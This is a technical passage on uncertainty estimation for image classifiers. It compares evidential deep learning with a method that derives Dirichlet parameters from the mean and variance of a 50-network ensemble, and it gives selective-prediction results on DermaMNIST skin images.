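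Distillation also does not train the network on unfamiliar inputs, because its loss, like the evidential loss, contains only training inputs. The original classifiers might disagree strongly about a new kind of image, but the distilled network never learns from that disagreement. It has to generalise from their small differences on familiar images.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki avoid this step by keeping the ensemble. They train ordinary softmax networks from different random starting points and, for each new input, find the Dirichlet with the same mean and variance as the networks' predictions. If the average probability of class $k$ is $\mu_k$ and the variance between networks is $\sigma_k^2$, the formula for the Dirichlet variance gives

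$$S = \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{\sigma_k^2} - 1, \qquad \alpha_k = \mu_k S$$

They average the estimates of $S$ over the classes. For a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.05 between networks gives a strength of 63, while one of 0.2 gives 3. The method uses no evidential training, so no gradient can vanish at zero evidence. However, the strength can fall below the number of classes $K$, which would make a vacuity of $K/S$ exceed 1. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki rank inputs by the total variance instead.

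The method was tested on 1,002 skin images from DermaMNIST. A variance threshold was chosen on separate data so that about 10% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, and was then applied to the test images.

| Method | Accuracy, all images (%) | Images accepted | Accuracy, accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 76.1 | 634 | 91.3 |
| Evidential, exponential activation | 75.2 | 559 | 91.4 |
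| Dirichlet from 50 networks | 79.7 | 701 | 89.9 |

The ensemble accepted more images, but with slightly more errors, so part of its higher coverage comes from an effectively looser threshold. It was also more accurate before it rejected any images, which is a common benefit of averaging 50 networks. The comparison supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the Dirichlet contributes.

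The 50 networks all learned from the same training set, so their disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on the random initialization. The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues shows how much it depends on the training data. Repeating the skin-image experiment with training sets of different sizes would show whether the ensemble's Dirichlet strength grows with the amount of data, as a count of evidence should.
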